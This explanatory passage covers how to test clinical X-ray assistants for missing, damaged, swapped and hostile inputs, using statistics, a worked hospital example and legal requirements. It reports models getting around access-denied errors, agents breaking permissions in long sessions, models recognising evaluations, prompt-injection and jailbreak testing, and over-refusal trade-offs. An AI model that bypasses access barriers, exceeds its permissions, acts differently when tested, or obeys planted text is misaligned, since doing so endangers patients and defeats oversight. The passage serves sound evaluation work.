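Questions that require the X-ray, such as whether a tube is in the right place, need a separate row because the assistant should decline them when the X-ray is missing.

An input can also be missing because the model doesn't have permission to open it. OpenAI tested how models react to barriers such as "access denied" errors. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. In a hospital, a model that gets around the error and opens a scan it isn't permitted to see should fail the test, even if its answer is correct.

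### Matched cases

In a matched design, the tester runs several versions of the same case that differ only in the fault. For example, the tester gives the model a patient's X-ray and note intact, then the note alone, then the note with a blurred X-ray. Any consistent change in the answers must come from the fault, since the patient, the question and the settings are the same. The tester should run the intact version at least twice to learn how much the answers vary without a fault.

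Matching also makes the results more precise. Suppose an assistant is right about 85% of 300 patients with intact X-rays and 80% with blurred ones. If the two groups contained different patients, the margin of error on the 5-point drop would be about 6 points, and the drop could be chance. With the same patients in both groups, only those whose result changed matter. If b patients went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, the drop and its standard error are

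drop = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 20, c = 5 and n = 300, the drop is 5 points and the standard error is 1.6 points, so the margin of error is about 3 points. The drop is now too large to attribute to chance.

OpenAI used a related method to test Auto-review, in which a second model approves or blocks some of an agent's commands. OpenAI edited real sessions so that an action was no longer allowed, for instance by deleting the part of the user's message that gave permission. It also replayed 5,000 unedited requests and measured how often the reviewer blocked them, to estimate how much ordinary work the reviewer would interrupt.

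### Grading the answer and the disclosure

Each reply needs two grades, one for whether the answer was right and one for whether the assistant disclosed the fault. A mirage can be correct, so accuracy alone can't distinguish an assistant that replies "the X-ray shows no pneumonia" when no X-ray arrived from one that replies "no X-ray arrived, but pneumonia is unlikely based on the note".

The disclosure has to appear in the final answer, where the doctor will read it. A mention in the model's reasoning or in a log file shouldn't count.

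Most teams will need an AI model to grade thousands of replies, and the grader's mistakes will affect the measured failure rate. If it misses 10% of failures, the true rate is about 1.1 times the measured one. False positives cause more trouble when failures are rare. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of good replies will report about 10 failures in 1,000 cases even if the assistant made none. A person should therefore check every flagged reply and a random sample of the rest. For example, when OpenAI tested its always-on agents at one setting, the grader flagged a single run in each of two tests, and manual review found that both were false positives.

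### Testing the whole product

OpenAI ran the broken-search test without the standard instructions that its own products use to discourage this kind of deception. That is a sensible way to study a model, but users get a product, and a product can do better or worse than the model inside it. The tester should cause faults in the product itself:

- Cancel an upload halfway, and upload a file that the product can't open.
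- Attach more files than the limit allows, and check whether the product drops one without warning.
- Continue a conversation until the image no longer fits in the model's context, then ask about it.
- Remove the image at each handoff between agents, so that the next agent gets only a summary.

Handoffs between agents need particular attention because small losses add up. If each of three handoffs loses 0.5% of images, the last agent lacks the image in about 1.5% of cases. Warnings can also be lost. If each agent passes on "the X-ray is missing" 95% of the time, the warning survives three handoffs only 86% of the time (0.95³). It is safer to use a separate field to record which files arrived, and have the software copy it from step to step, than to rely on each agent to pass the information on. The tester can then compare this record with the claims in the final report.

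The evaluation should also introduce some faults late in a long session. OpenAI gave its always-on agents a series of related tasks and checked whether they stayed within the permission they had for each one. When the number of tasks between the first and the last rose from five to ten, the share of sessions with moderate violations rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. These were permission violations rather than invented images, but an assistant might also lose track of which files it has received.

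### What zero failures can show

If an assistant fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit p is 0.99%. An assistant that fails 1% of the time would therefore pass all 300 about one time in 20. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. With one, two or three failures in 300 trials, the upper limits are 1.6%, 2.1% and 2.6% respectively.

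OpenAI reports that its always-on agents passed all 151 tasks in which notifications encouraged them to act wrongly, and all 17 in which someone explicitly changed their permissions partway through. The upper limits on the failure rates are about 2% for the 151 tasks and 16% for the 17. In discussing other tests, OpenAI warns that finding no failures doesn't establish that a model will behave well in other settings.

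The formula requires independent trials. If groups of m cases share something, such as the same hostile message, a common approximation for the number of cases they are worth is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Take 1,000 cases made by placing each of 50 messages on 20 X-rays. With ρ at 0.2, they are worth about 208 independent cases, and a clean result has an upper limit of 1.4%, not 0.3%.

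A pass mark of zero failures also rejects many good systems. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If it is tested this way on four different faults, its chance of passing all four tests is only 30%. Allowing up to four failures in 1,000 trials requires equally strong evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and this assistant would pass all four tests 99% of the time.

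### A worked example

Suppose a hospital is testing an assistant for chest X-rays and notes. It collects intact records from 1,000 patients, and radiologists check 300 of them. The tests of missing inputs can use all 1,000 patients without involving radiologists, because what the assistant should disclose doesn't depend on what the X-ray showed. The tests of hostile inputs also use all 1,000, and the hospital compares each answer with the one for the intact version. The tests of damaged inputs use only the 300 checked patients, because radiologists have to judge whether each finding is still visible. The tests of swapped inputs also use only these 300.

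The hospital sets each limit according to how much harm the failure could do, then works out how many failures it can allow and still be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below the limit. The results are invented.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Cases | Limit | Failures allowed | Failures found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs intact | Says that an input is missing or unusable | 1,000 | 2% | 12 | 9 | Pass |
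| X-ray absent | Describes an X-ray or doesn't disclose its absence | 1,000 | 1% | 4 | 1 | Pass |
| X-ray damaged | Rules out a finding that is no longer visible | 300 | 5% | 8 | 21 | Fail |
| X-ray swapped | Reads it without noting the mismatch | 300 | 5% | 8 | 64 | Fail |
| X-ray hostile | Changes its findings to match the planted text | 1,000 | 1% | 4 | 3 | Pass |
| Note absent | Invents a history or doesn't disclose the absence | 1,000 | 1% | 4 | 0 | Pass |
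| Note damaged | Makes up the text that was cut off | 300 | 5% | 8 | 5 | Pass |
| Note swapped | Uses it without noting the mismatch | 300 | 5% | 8 | 19 | Fail |
| Note hostile | Follows the planted instruction | 1,000 | 1% | 4 | 0 | Pass |

The first row measures false alarms. In a department that takes 200 X-rays a day, a 2% limit allows up to four needless interruptions, which the staff might tolerate.

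A fail means the hospital hasn't shown that the rate is low enough. With 19 failures in 300, the true rate for swapped notes could still be under 5%, since an assistant with a rate of exactly 5% would have at least 19 failures nearly one time in five. With 64 failures, the true rate for swapped X-rays is clearly above 5%.

The best fix for swapped inputs is outside the model. Two patients' chest X-rays can look so alike that nobody could spot a swap from the images, but software can compare the patient number in the file with the one in the record. For damaged X-rays, the hospital could add a sharpness check before the model runs. The hospital should then retest the whole product, because a strict check could push false alarms over their limit.

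The retest needs new patients, because a team that reuses the same ones may fix only the cases that failed and leave the cause in place. Even with new patients, repeated retests make it easier to pass by chance. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing a 300-case test with no failures allowed. If the team can repeat the test ten times on new samples and keep the best result, the chance rises to about 40%.

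### Where testers disagree

Across all the tests, the invented assistant failed only 122 of 6,200 cases, or 2%, but it missed 21% of swapped X-rays. Setting a separate failure limit for each test in advance keeps a low average from hiding a result like this. The worst result can overstate the true failure rate, though, because it is partly bad luck. If nine tests of 300 cases each have a true failure rate of 5%, the highest of the nine measured rates will be around 7%. Checking the worst result on new cases helps correct for this.

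For accidental faults, it also makes sense to weight each result by how often the fault occurs. Suppose that in a year a hospital loses 500 X-rays and attaches 50 to the wrong patient. At the measured rates, the assistant would mishandle about one missing X-ray every two years and about 11 swapped ones every year. This weighting doesn't work for hostile inputs because attackers will use whichever route succeeds, so the worst result matters most.

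Testers also have to choose between fixed attacks and attackers who adapt. Fixed attacks take little effort to run and let a team compare versions, but they go out of date. OpenAI notes in its GPT-5.4 system card that its injection tests came from the same data as the model's training, so they couldn't measure how it would handle new attacks. When it released GPT-5.2, OpenAI had already warned that such tests include only known attacks and so make models look more robust than they are.

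Comparisons on fixed attacks can mislead in another way, because attacks written to beat old models make new ones look good. In one of OpenAI's tests of harmful biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and Astra refused 97.3%, but the attacking models had been told to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI drew half of the prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used in training. This makes Astra's score more convincing, but the comparison is still biased against Sol. A product team can keep a fixed set of attacks to spot regressions and also give an adaptive attacker a fixed number of attempts before each release.

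Public tests let outsiders check the work, but their questions can end up in training data. Private tests avoid this but are hard to verify, and they still need a text-only check. Filtering the questions with a method like B-Clean would make the test depend on which models did the filtering. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and some sample cases, give the remaining cases to an independent tester, and replace part of the set at each release.

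Models that recognise tests are harder to deal with. When OpenAI had Astra redo the final step of real coding tasks in a simulation, the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such signs in 41.1% of its samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

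Missing-image tests are probably easy to recognise, since a lone question about an absent picture looks like a trick. Testers can make them more realistic by deleting attachments from real, anonymised sessions. They can also exclude cases in which the model mentioned being tested. When OpenAI did this with its coding simulation, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer in the full set. But excluding cases makes a result with no failures weaker evidence of safety. If a model mentioned being tested in 41% of 300 trials, 177 would remain, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 1% to 1.7%. This method also misses cases in which the model recognises a test without saying so.

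The last dispute is over how much abstention to accept. In OpenAI's tests of biology requests, unsafe replies to the most serious requests fell from 5.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% with Astra, while unnecessary refusals of harmless ones rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. Most people would accept that trade-off for dangerous biology, but they might not in a clinic, where staff who get too many false warnings learn to ignore the real ones. OpenAI also cautions that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores against attacks may come from a general tendency to refuse.

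### Legal requirements

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". These can arise in the system or its surroundings, so the rule seems to cover missing and damaged inputs. Developers can use backups and fail-safe plans to comply. Systems must also resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses, including through inputs designed to make a model fail. Developers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

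These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and emergency triage. For AI in products that already need safety approval, including many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to apply the Act less directly to medical devices, so manufacturers should check the current text before relying on that date.

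Since 2 August 2025, the Act has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models and to carry out and document adversarial testing, to find and reduce systemic risks. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers of medical device software to reduce the risks from a "single fault condition" as far as possible. A scan that fails to load would seem to count as one, which gives manufacturers a reason to test for it now instead of waiting until 2028.

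Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary unless a contract or another law makes it binding. Under its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, organisations should evaluate a system's security and show that it can fail safely, particularly when it has to work beyond the limits of its knowledge. NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, updated in March 2025, covers altered inputs and direct and indirect prompt injection, and could serve as a checklist for tests of hostile inputs.

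The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that analyses medical images for diagnosis, so an assistant sold for reading X-rays would need to meet its rules. Since 2 February 2026, those rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international quality standard that requires manufacturers to validate that a device works for its intended use. A law in force since March 2023 also requires makers of connected devices to plan how to find and fix security weaknesses. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends reporting an AI device's performance for different groups of patients, and its list of threats to consider includes altered inputs that fool the model.

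Article 15, the Medical Device Regulation and the NIST framework set no numerical limits. The manufacturer has to choose figures such as the 1% and 5% in the worked example, and be ready to justify them to a regulator.
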